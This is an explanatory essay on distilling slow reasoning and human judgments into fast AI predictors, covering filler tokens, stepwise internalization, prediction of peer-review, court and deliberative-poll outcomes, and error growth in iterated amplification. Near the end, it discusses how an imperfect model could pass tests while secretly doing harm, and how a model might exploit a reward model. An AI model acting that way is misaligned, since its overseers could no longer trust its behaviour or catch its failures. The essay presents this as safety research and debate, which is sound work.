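Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a problem called 3SUM. The task is to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, the answer is yes for the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

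A model can check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero by giving each pair of numbers its own dot. Four numbers form six pairs, so six dots are enough. At each dot, one layer adds the pair, and the next layer checks whether a third number brings the total to zero. The model can do all six calculations at once, and then only has to check whether any of them produced a match.

Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer with 34 million weights on this task. It got every answer right with dots and failed on longer lists without them. It learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the work into independent pairs. Training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not work. At the time, commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler.

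Newer models can benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined how this works in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve a system of equations, such as finding 3*b* − 79 when *a* = 51 and *b* = 2*a* − 21. Filler raised accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2.

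To see what the models were computing, the researchers converted the internal values at each filler position into the words or numbers they most resembled. In questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first atomic number appeared early in the filler and the second one later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

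The stored values also affected the answer. The researchers copied the internal values at the filler positions from one question into a second question. In questions that added a number to one fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

On the equations, the model formed the intermediate results in the same order across its layers with or without filler. Filler thus appears to spread the usual single-pass computation over more positions, which differs from working through the steps in writing.

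Filler can raise accuracy even when the model can't use it to work on the problem. In one test by Baherwani and colleagues, using counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler positions from using the question or anything else before them. But in Claude Opus 4.5, filler after the question raised multiplication accuracy by nine percentage points, while filler before it made almost no difference. This is what we would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

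Repeating a question has its own advantage because a transformer reads from left to right and processes the beginning of the question before it has seen the end. In the second copy, the model can use the whole question when it processes each word. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested 70 combinations of model and benchmark without written reasoning. Repeating the prompt clearly helped in 47 and clearly hurt in none.

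### Is the answer already there when the reasoning starts?

If a model had worked out the answer before it began to write, its written reasoning would be unnecessary. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens by training a probe, a small network that takes a model's internal values as input, to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. Other probes predicted the next few words and the total length of the reasoning.

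They used 12 tasks of three kinds:

- Problems with explicit steps: deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, finding whether two points lie on the same loop, and finding the largest sum of a subsequence.
- Mathematics and logic problems: three collections of mathematics problems and two of logic puzzles.
- Knowledge and reading: general knowledge, science questions and questions about long texts.

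The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on these tasks. On the odd-or-even task, the probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. The models had the whole question from the start, so they could in principle have found the answer earlier. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, they did little better than guessing.

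On knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few words of the reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning. They seem to reflect a rough first impression rather than a finished solution.

The models also showed little sign of planning their reasoning in advance. The probe predicted the reasoning's length well only on tasks where it depended mainly on the length of the question. The probe may have missed information stored in a form it couldn't detect, but the sudden jump on the odd-or-even task is hard to explain if the models already had the answer.

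A fast predictor can still safely replace reasoning on some easy questions, but there were few of these in a test by Xu and colleagues. They had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning when the probe was very confident about the answer after five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the odd-or-even ones. Across all 12 tasks, this cut reasoning by only 2.8% and accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

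Cutting a model's reasoning short can be worse than skipping it. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models with only 10 to 70% of the tokens they needed for their reasoning. With 10%, Gemini, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek did worse than with no written reasoning at all, although Grok still did well.

### Training a model to skip the steps

Ordinary models have little reason to learn long silent calculations, since they can usually write out the steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models specifically to do without them. They call the method stepwise internalization:

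1. The model learns to write out all the steps before the answer.
2. The researchers remove the first few tokens of the written steps from the training examples, and the model trains until it can manage without them.
3. They remove a few more tokens and continue the training.
4. This goes on until only the question and the answer remain.

For 12 × 34, for instance, the full solution gives the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. The model first learns to leave out 48, then 360 as well. At each stage, it has to compute only slightly more internally than before.

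With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million weights, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. With standard training, it couldn't go beyond four digits. The much larger models that Baherwani and colleagues tested failed at five digits, but they had no special training for the task, so their failure doesn't show that such products are too hard for a transformer to predict directly.

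As with long additions, though, a longer answer gives the model more forward passes, up to 18 here.

Stepwise internalization also worked to some extent on school math word problems. After this training, Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, solved just over half of the problems in the GSM8K collection without writing any steps, though writing out the steps was still more accurate.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training fails. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four pairs of digits and on the carry from the columns to its right. A model has to combine all of this to improve its answer for the middle digits. With ordinary training, the model learned the easy digits at the ends of the answer and then stopped improving.

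A model trained by stepwise internalization had found a better method. It multiplied pairs of digits, stored the results at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed. Bai and colleagues then trained a new model without any written steps, but with the added objective of predicting the running sum for each column. This model learned to multiply four-digit numbers. Its network was already large enough without the added objective, but training on answers alone had not led to the right method. The intermediate labels for parity described earlier help for a similar reason.

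### Distilling several kinds of slow thinking

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues tried a simpler approach. The title uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. They had a language model, Llama 2 70B, answer questions several times by a slow method and kept the consistent answers. They then trained the model to give those answers immediately, rather than removing the steps gradually.

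They tried this with four slow methods:

| Slow method | What the model does before answering | Did distillation work? |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 Attention | Rewrites the question without irrelevant or biased details | Yes |
| Rephrase and Respond | Restates the question more clearly | Yes |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Judges an answer by several criteria and combines the judgments | Yes |
| Chain of thought | Works through a mathematics problem step by step | No |

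In one task for the second method, the model had to join the last letters of several words, and distillation raised its accuracy from 30% to 98%. This was higher than the slow method's accuracy, probably because the researchers had removed inconsistent answers from the training data. But on GSM8K mathematics problems, the model's direct answers were about as poor after distillation as before.

The first two methods mainly help a model understand a question, which it can learn to do better in a single pass. But in working through a mathematics problem, each step depends on the new result of the one before. The third method is the most relevant to supervision, since it resembles the way an overseer considers a piece of work from several angles. Its success is encouraging, but each judgment took only a few model calls, far less work than a week of human research.

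The training method may partly explain the failure on mathematics. Deng and colleagues had some success on the same collection by removing the steps gradually, although they used different models and more specific training.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler by rewarding correct answers and letting the model choose its own filler. The training improved its arithmetic and gave it strong preferences for certain filler, such as lists of colours or fruits for multiplication. But after training, it gained no lasting advantage from using filler. Rewarding final answers did not teach it to use the extra positions for longer calculations.

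### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning is a compromise between direct prediction and written reasoning, in which the model carries out intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of text. In Coconut, a method introduced in 2024, the model's internal values at the end of one pass become the input to the next. Unlike filler, this lets each step build on the result of the one before, so it adds sequential work.

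A step can also hold more information than a single word, and may keep several possible answers open at once. But running more steps doesn't always help. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to take a preset number of latent steps. In many cases, a model gave a wrong answer after the full number of steps but would have answered correctly if it had stopped early.

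Chen and colleagues traced the model through six steps of a problem that required following links in a graph. The model first considered points close to the start, then points further away, and then possible answers. In some cases, the right answer became the most likely one, but later steps then made another answer more likely.

The researchers trained a small predictor to estimate how much progress remained and used it to decide when to stop. This improved accuracy in every setting they tested, by up to 7.2 percentage points, and reduced the number of latent steps by up to 29%. On one collection of arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a version of GPT-2 rose from 71.7% to 78.9%. The models were small and the problems were simple, so the results may not carry over to large models or longer reasoning.

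Latent reasoning reduces the compute a slow process needs but does not remove its steps. If a target process needs a thousand steps that all depend on each other, a latent reasoner may still need many passes to follow it.

### Much distillation copies the reasoning

Many models described as distilled still write out their reasoning and have not learned to skip any of it. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 responses, most of which contained the full written reasoning of its large model R1. The smaller models learned to reason at length in a similar way.

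This reduces the computation needed for each token. R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights per token, so a model with 7 billion weights needs roughly a fifth as much computation. But if the smaller model also writes 10,000 tokens before answering, it still needs 10,000 passes in sequence. The step horizon also still matters, because the smaller model can make a mistake at any point.

Training can shorten the reasoning without removing it. The smaller model that Xu and colleagues trained on their 12 tasks wrote roughly a tenth as much as Qwen3-32B and reached a similar overall accuracy. This suggests that much of a general model's written reasoning is unnecessary once a model has been trained on a particular kind of problem. The two models differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much reasoning the training removed.

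## How well can slow human judgments be predicted?

Models predict slow human judgments better than chance, but usually not well enough to replace them. In a small 2018 experiment, the best methods did only modestly better than always guessing 50%. A 2026 model was right 68% of the time when predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best possible accuracy may be about 80%. Language models that simulated public deliberations did worse, often getting the direction of opinion change wrong. None of these studies measured how a model's accuracy changes when people deliberate longer.

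### Using fast judgments to predict slow ones

Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so in their 2018 project Evans and colleagues tried adding many fast ones to the training data. Someone who is sure after 15 seconds that a statement is false will probably still think so several minutes later, but someone who answers 50% could later settle on any probability. A model that learns which fast judgments are likely to last should need fewer slow ones. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the research organization that ran the project with Oxford researchers, compares the problem to the first distillation step in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

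The researchers designed two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. In the other task, they judged whether a political statement was true, and could search the web. They gave each answer as a probability and could change it as time passed. The table shows the total time they had for each answer.

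| Task | Fast | Medium | Slow | Questions | People | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi comparisons | 15 seconds | 75 seconds | 4¼ minutes | 2,379 | 619 | 18,577 |
| Political statements | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 1,769 | 594 | 7,974 |

More than 800 people gave over 25,000 judgments in total. The models had to predict a particular person's slow answer, whether or not it was right. In one version of the test, the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgments in the training data.

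Predictions were scored by mean squared error, so lower scores are better. If a person says 90% and the model predicts 60%, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09.

| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 97% hidden | Statements, all slow labels | Statements, 97% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
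| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow labels, the best method had 29% less error than guessing 50% on Fermi questions and 10% less on political statements. Hiding nearly all of these labels removed about a third of the improvement, which is mildly encouraging for relying on fast judgments.

One of the two best methods predicted a person's judgment using only the judgments that people had already made about the same question, ignoring the question's text and the person's identity. A distilled overseer would have to predict judgments about questions that nobody has answered yet, which this method can't do.

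The two clairvoyant baselines had access to the right answers. The first predicted that everyone would give the right answer with complete confidence, and did much worse than guessing 50%. The second, the clairvoyant mean, predicted the typical judgment for true statements or for false ones, depending on the right answer. On political statements, this beat every method without access to the answers, so a model with better knowledge of the facts could probably improve on the 2018 results. But the clairvoyant mean still reduced error by less than a fifth compared with guessing 50%. To predict people's conclusions well, a model also has to predict which questions they will get wrong and how confident they will be.

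The first baseline's error also shows how hard the questions were, because it is the average squared distance between people's slow judgments and the truth. On political statements, people's error was 0.242, slightly below the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

### What went wrong, and what a better test would need

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but the difference was smaller than they had hoped. People could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took only 30 seconds. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, which made real differences between people hard to distinguish from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models could not learn to predict people's responses from a question's wording.

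An earlier pilot had found a larger benefit from extra time. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop talk, reports how often the average judgment was on the right side of 50%. This rose from 59% after 5 seconds to 79% after up to 320 seconds for Fermi questions, and from 56% after 20 seconds to 65% after up to nine minutes for political statements. However, the pilot used paid online workers, and the researchers found it hard to stop such workers from looking up the Fermi answers, so some of the improvement may have come from cheating.

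A better test would use questions where more work keeps improving the answer, collect many answers from each person, and include far more questions. Evans and colleagues suggest that millions might be enough, most of them with only fast judgments.

The test should also measure how well people agree with themselves, which the 2018 project did not do. Suppose people answer the same questions again after forgetting their first answers, and their two slow answers have a mean squared difference of 0.12. No predictor could then have an error below 0.06, half that difference, because the difference includes random variation in both answers and a predictor's error includes the variation in only one. Without this measurement, we can't tell whether an error of 0.098 is close to the best possible.

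### Forecasting one researcher's verdicts

In another experiment inspired by IDA, people rather than models made the predictions. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industrialization more than continental Europe's had. Forecasters predicted how likely she would think each claim was after researching it for about 45 minutes. She then spent six hours investigating eight of the claims, chosen at random. The forecasters did not know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them.

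The combined forecast of 19 people, recruited mainly through forecasting platforms and the effective altruism community, scored about the same as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens, while paid online workers scored about the same as giving it a 5% chance. Van Nostrand had also thought about each claim for three minutes and then predicted her own conclusions, and she did no better than the online workers. Averaging makes forecasts less overconfident, which may partly explain the first group's advantage.

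These forecasts cost about 20% more per question than Van Nostrand's own research and provided about 73% as much value for the money. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might have been more economical.

The experiment is too small to give a reliable accuracy figure. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their opinions removed, before reaching her verdicts. This may have brought her verdicts closer to the forecasts. To test her consistency, she researched two claims for another three hours each and reconsidered the others a week later. Her answers were very consistent, but she reread her old notes, which is an easier test than repeating the research.

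### Peer review

Large language models can read the case itself, so they don't need other people's answers to the same question. Peer review is a convenient test because conferences have published thousands of decisions. Three or four reviewers typically assess a paper, the authors respond, and a senior reviewer weighs the arguments.

*PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) trained models with 7 billion weights to predict the decision from the paper alone, with no written reasoning. It used 25,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected, and tested the models on papers from 2025 and 2026.

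| Predictor | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Simple features, such as length and references to figures | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, reading text | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, reading page images | 65.6% |
| PaperScorer, reading text | 66.0% |
| PaperScorer, reading page images | 68.3% |
| Estimated limit for any predictor | 80.2% |

Here, small models that answered immediately did slightly better than much larger ones that reasoned first. Small models trained to reason, with rewards for correct predictions, got only 55 to 56% right. A single accept-or-reject label is partly random and gives a model little information about which reasoning was good.

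The estimated limit comes from experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, which sent some papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about roughly 23% of them. Konan and colleagues assumed that each paper has its own probability of acceptance and fitted a smooth distribution of these probabilities to the results. They estimated that the best possible accuracy was 83% at the real acceptance rate, or 80% with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

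The limit on prediction accuracy depends on the assumed spread of uncertainty across papers. At the actual acceptance rate, 23% disagreement is compatible with a limit of 77% if every paper is either certain or a coin toss, and with a limit of 87% if all papers are equally uncertain.

PaperScorer was most accurate on papers that reviewers rated very low or very high, and close to chance on papers with middling ratings, where deliberation presumably matters most. Its accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points when the researchers squeezed ten pages into one image, which left the underlying model able to read about 30% of the text. Much of its accuracy may therefore come from a paper's general appearance rather than from the arguments that reviewers consider.

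The researchers removed authors' names and any formatting that would reveal acceptance. They also tested whether GPT-5.5, whose training data extends past the 2025 decisions, could recall the outcomes. The outcomes it claimed to recall were no more accurate than chance after the researchers corrected for its tendency to answer "accept". However, authors could revise the ICLR papers after seeing the reviews, so the versions used may reflect the deliberation the model was meant to predict.

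In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, the makers of an AI reviewing tool report testing it on 147 submissions to ICLR 2025. The tool scored a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one 75% of the time, and a single human reviewer did so 84% of the time. The comparison gives the human reviewer an advantage, because that reviewer's score helped determine the decision.

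*Style over Substance?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 papers were closer to the average human score than another human reviewer's were. But a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score will usually be close to the average too. On the ranking measure, Claude reached only 71%.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) controls more strictly for leaked outcomes. It uses only decisions made after the model's knowledge cutoff, and one analysis also excludes 70 papers that were online before that date. On the remaining 230, the model ranked accepted papers above rejected ones 83% of the time (95% interval 77 to 87%). PaperScorer scored 74% on ICLR, but on a different set of papers, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is better.

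Results for machine learning may not apply to other fields. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) examined finance and accounting, where editors say their decisions depend on how much a paper contributes. A model given a simple prompt rated papers' originality and significance, but its ratings contained no information about how much the papers contributed.

### Court rulings

Leaks are harder to prevent in legal data, because researchers often have no description of a case from before the ruling. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. Its models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the final judgment, and predicted whether the claimant won, lost or had some other outcome.

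The best model scored 0.623 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the three outcomes equal weight. Two legal experts with the same information scored about 0.51. But annotators found hints of the outcome in 26% of the test claims. A model that used only 200 telltale phrases, such as "respondents failed to", scored 0.561, also better than the experts.

When Watson and colleagues removed these phrases and retrained the model, it still scored 0.616, so the phrases weren't necessary. This control is only partial, because judges choose which facts to include when they justify a decision, and deleting phrases doesn't undo that choice. The researchers also used a language model to find the phrases, and its results matched those of two legal reviewers on only 53% and 67% of a sample.

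*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) trained a model on 15 years of data to learn the preferences of individual US Supreme Court justices. In the term that began in October 2024, the model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes, and beat human crowds on outcomes. A term has only about 60 argued cases, so the 82% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

The Court overturns most of the decisions it reviews, so a model that always predicted reversal would look fairly accurate. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other general-purpose models on every case argued in the term after the models' release, so the rulings could not have been in their training data. They found that conventional measures overstated the models' performance.

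### Opinions after organized deliberation

A deliberative poll is closer to the kind of reflection an overseer might do. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 simulated citizens for each of six language models, using real participants' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

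| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 31–49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority against construction, while the real panel favoured it. The real panel's opinion hardly changed during its three-day session, so its previous survey result would have predicted the outcome almost exactly.

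Exchanging arguments also had little effect on the outcomes of the simulated debates. When the simulated citizens could not see each other's contributions, the final shares differed by at most nine percentage points. All six models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly. To test whether this prior information affected the simulation, Jang and colleagues repeated it with a fictional name for the plant, and no model's result moved more than two points closer to the real panel's.

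*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports similar failures with data from America in One Room, a 2019 event for 526 American voters. Participants' hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale. Citizens simulated by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile after reading balanced briefings. Hostility fell five to seven times as much as in real people with three other models, and hardly changed with DeepSeek V3.

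When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. So a simulated change of mind may not be a response to the arguments. The comparison with people is imperfect because the models only read briefings, while the real participants also deliberated together.

In these tests, a model simulates each participant. A model trained directly on the results of many deliberative polls might do better, as PaperScorer did in peer review, but there are far fewer polls than conference papers to train on.

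### Do any of these studies vary the length of deliberation?

The peer-review and court studies don't record how long people spent on each verdict. The 2018 project varied the time, but only up to eight minutes, and it scored predictions of only the slow judgments. Van Nostrand gave both three-minute and 45-minute judgments, but the forecasters predicted only the longer ones. The Korean poll surveyed people at several stages over a much longer period, but it covered only one issue. The models were also wrong about people's opinions at the start, so their later errors don't show that longer deliberation is harder to predict.

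## Do errors build up over repeated distillation, and can they be caught?

Errors can build up quickly over repeated distillation, because each round of training uses answers from the round before. Majority votes can keep errors low, but only if copies of the model make different mistakes. A system can also run the full deliberation when the predictor is unsure, check a random sample of answers, or have two models debate a long argument. These checks work best on familiar questions and on conclusions that don't depend on every step being right. Models are often overconfident on longer and unfamiliar problems, where a predictor most needs checking.

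### How quickly errors can multiply

Suppose that in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the amplified system combines *b* subanswers from the current model, each wrong with probability at most *e*, and makes no mistakes in combining them. The chance that at least one subanswer is wrong is then at most *b* × *e*. If the next model's imperfect copying adds an error of δ, then

new error ≤ *b* × old error + δ.

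The table shows this bound for two subanswers per question, with the starting error and δ both at 0.1%.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at most | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 25.5% | 51.1% | no limit |

The bound exceeds 100% by round nine, so it no longer limits the error. To keep it below 1% for 20 rounds, the starting error and δ would both have to be below about one in 210 million.

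How fast errors build up depends heavily on the number of subanswers. If each question reduces to a single easier question, *b* is 1 and each round adds only δ, so six rounds allow an error of 0.7%. This may be one reason the language model that learned addition by shortening each sum one digit at a time stayed accurate for 22 rounds.

### Why real errors can be smaller or larger

Real errors can be well below the bound, partly because a wrong subanswer doesn't always change the final answer. A network can also learn the rule behind noisy training data. Suppose 5% of the sums in a training set have random wrong answers. The network would have to memorize each mistake separately to reproduce it, while the ordinary rule for addition gives the other 95% of the answers. If the network learns the rule, it will be more accurate than its training data. But in the 2018 IDA experiment, the distilled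 model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying.

Consistent mistakes can pass from one model to the next, because a network can learn a wrong rule as easily as a right one. If every copy of the model answers that 1900 was a leap year, the training data will contain only that answer. The next model will learn the mistake too, and more data from the same source won't correct it.

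Errors can exceed the bound if the subquestions are unlike the questions used to measure the model's accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong about every century year and right about everything else. If questions about century years make up 0.1% of the test, its measured error is 0.1%. But if 5% of the next, harder set of questions depend on a century year, up to 5% of the amplified answers could be wrong, although the bound is only 0.2%.

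### Voting before each distillation

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. Three agents discuss a decision, and each suggests an action. They then vote on which suggestions are acceptable. If each agent has a small, independent chance of behaving badly, two will rarely do so at once, and two good agents may be able to outvote a bad one.

In a simple version for IDA, the system produces three independent amplified answers to each training question, and the next model trains on the majority answer. In the example above, each amplified answer in the first round is wrong at most 0.2% of the time, so the majority is wrong at most about 0.0012% of the time. Distillation then adds its usual 0.1% error.

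| Round | Bound without voting | Bound with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.101% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.101% |
| 6 | 12.7% | 0.101% |
| 9 | no limit | 0.101% |

This triples the compute needed for each training answer. The increase doesn't compound from round to round, because each distilled model still answers in one call.

Voting works only while errors are fairly rare. If δ is 2%, the bound settles at about 3%, but if δ is 3%, it keeps growing despite the votes.

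The vote also happens before distillation, so it can't remove the error that the final distillation step adds. However many answers the system collects, the final model in this example can still be wrong 0.1% of the time.

Voting doesn't remove mistakes that all the copies share. If they share half of the error in the example, that half still doubles every round, and the bound reaches about 6.4% after six rounds. Splitting each question in several ways or training several networks could make the answers more independent, but networks trained on similar data may still share mistakes.

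Christiano pointed out further difficulties with open-ended questions, which may have many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the agents can't recognize each other's good answers, voting can't reduce the error below 1%. Judging each other's suggestions also leaves the agents less time for the question itself. The scheme works only if amplification adds more ability than the lost time takes away. Christiano thought this was plausible but far from certain.

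### Objections to training on an overseer's answers

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a detailed criticism of Christiano's approach, and Christiano replied point by point. Much of the criticism concerned imperfect copying. An exact copy of a careful person would be as trustworthy as that person, but a trained model is only an approximate copy, and whether it is safe depends on how it differs from the person. If it is only slightly less intelligent, it is probably safe. But if all we know is that people couldn't tell it from the original in tests, it could still differ in any way that people can't detect.

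Yudkowsky compared this to asking an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Running the program shows whether it solves them, but not whether it also secretly sends radio signals.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said the approach did not rely on it. In his plan, a stronger overseer would inspect the weaker model's internal workings for harmful side effects, and separate training would deal with the worst cases. Copying errors might then make the model less capable without making it harmful. He described both the inspection and the training as hard unsolved problems.

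Another objection was that imitation can be harder than doing the task well. For example, imitating a particular historical Go master well enough to fool scholars is harder than beating that master. A network that could imitate people closely might therefore already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano accepted this as another reason not to depend on close imitation. Predicting verdicts is easier because the predictor only has to match the final answer.

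Yudkowsky also doubted that combining good assistants produces a good system. Many assistants who each work for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic might together invent a method that requires advanced calculus. None of them may understand the procedure they are following, in which case their good intentions wouldn't control what it does. Distillation would then train the next model on the results.

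Christiano replied that the plan is to start with weak agents that don't pursue harmful goals and combine them only in ways that don't introduce such goals, so the argument did not assume that every combination of good parts is good. He thought the disagreement was mainly about whether intellectual work can be split into small parts, and suggested testing this on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed catching untrustworthy predictions by training about a million different predictors and consulting a real person when they disagree. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take millions of samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano expected to need far fewer, but agreed that a scheme that made AI a million times slower would be useless, and thought even ten times slower was probably too much. By then he had become pessimistic about using so many predictors and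 more hopeful about inspecting a model's internal workings.

### Rare and severe failures

A model that is right 99.9% of the time will make about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions. Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though approving an unsafe bridge is far more serious than misspelling a word.

Later critics have disagreed about how much error a powerful AI system could safely have. Some see no reason to expect disaster from small training errors, because models trained on slightly biased human ratings usually perform only slightly worse. Others reply that a system acting a vast number of times needs to be almost perfect if any single mistake could be catastrophic. Both can be right, because a system can perform well on average and still have a significant chance of causing at least one disaster.

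A low average error rate also gives little protection against someone looking for failures. If the error rate is 0.1%, a person asking random questions will find a mistake after about 1,000 attempts on average, and a skilled attacker will usually need fewer. A model trained to score well with a reward model can find such failures too.

Christiano proposed three approaches to improving the worst case:

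- Adversarial training: people or models search for inputs likely to cause a severe failure, and the model trains on them.
- Verification: researchers prove that the model can't fail badly on a whole class of inputs.
- Transparency: researchers study the model's internal workings to see what could make it fail.

The AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) describes an early attempt at adversarial training. Ziegler's group trained a language model to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, a judgment no simple program can make. Training on examples that fooled the model roughly doubled the time people needed to find new ones. People could still find them, so the method made failures rarer but did not eliminate them.

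### Falling back on the slow process

Because distillation is unlikely to be perfect, Evans and colleagues suggest using the slower amplified system when the fast model is likely to be wrong. A system could learn when the amplified system is worth the extra time, or simply use it whenever the fast model's confidence is low.

Suppose that the fast model is wrong on 10% of questions. It flags 15% of all questions as uncertain, and these include nine-tenths of its errors. For 1,000 questions, the numbers are:

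| | Questions | Fast model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sent to the slow process | 150 | 90 |
| Not flagged, accepted | 850 | 10 |

If the slow process takes 100 times as much compute as one fast call, running the fast model on all 1,000 questions and the slow process on the 150 flagged ones takes the equivalent of 16,000 fast calls. That is 16 per question, compared with 100 if the slow process handled every question. If the slow process is always right, the only remaining errors are the ten that the fast model did not flag, or 1% of all questions.

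Fallback can also limit how much errors grow over rounds. If a system rechecks its flagged subanswers before combining them, only the errors it misses affect the next round. With two subanswers per question, the error bound levels off if the checks catch more than half of the errors. If they catch nine-tenths, an initial error of 0.1% never rises above 0.125%.

All of this depends on the model flagging the questions it is more likely to get wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the 15% of questions it flagged would contain only about 15% of its errors. Checking them would take the same amount of work, but 8.5% of all answers would still be wrong.

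The fallback can also make mistakes if it isn't the target process. In Chen and colleagues' tests of program outputs, for example, the best model was wrong on 23% of long runs even with reasoning on.

### Do models know when they will be wrong?

For fallback, a model mainly needs to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. Confidence that is too high overall matters less, because a designer can choose the cutoff using a sample of checked answers. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate at each possible cutoff, allows for the limited size of the sample, and chooses the least strict cutoff that meets a target error rate. The guarantee on the error rate holds only if later questions are like those in the sample.

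Current models can usually rank their answers, to some extent, by how likely they are to be right, but they tend to be too confident. Across several sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose with confidence, and models reported an average of 88% confidence in their preferred answers. But they did not adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. On an easy task, where an answer only had to be within 20 years of the truth, they reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time. On harder tasks they tended to be overconfident.

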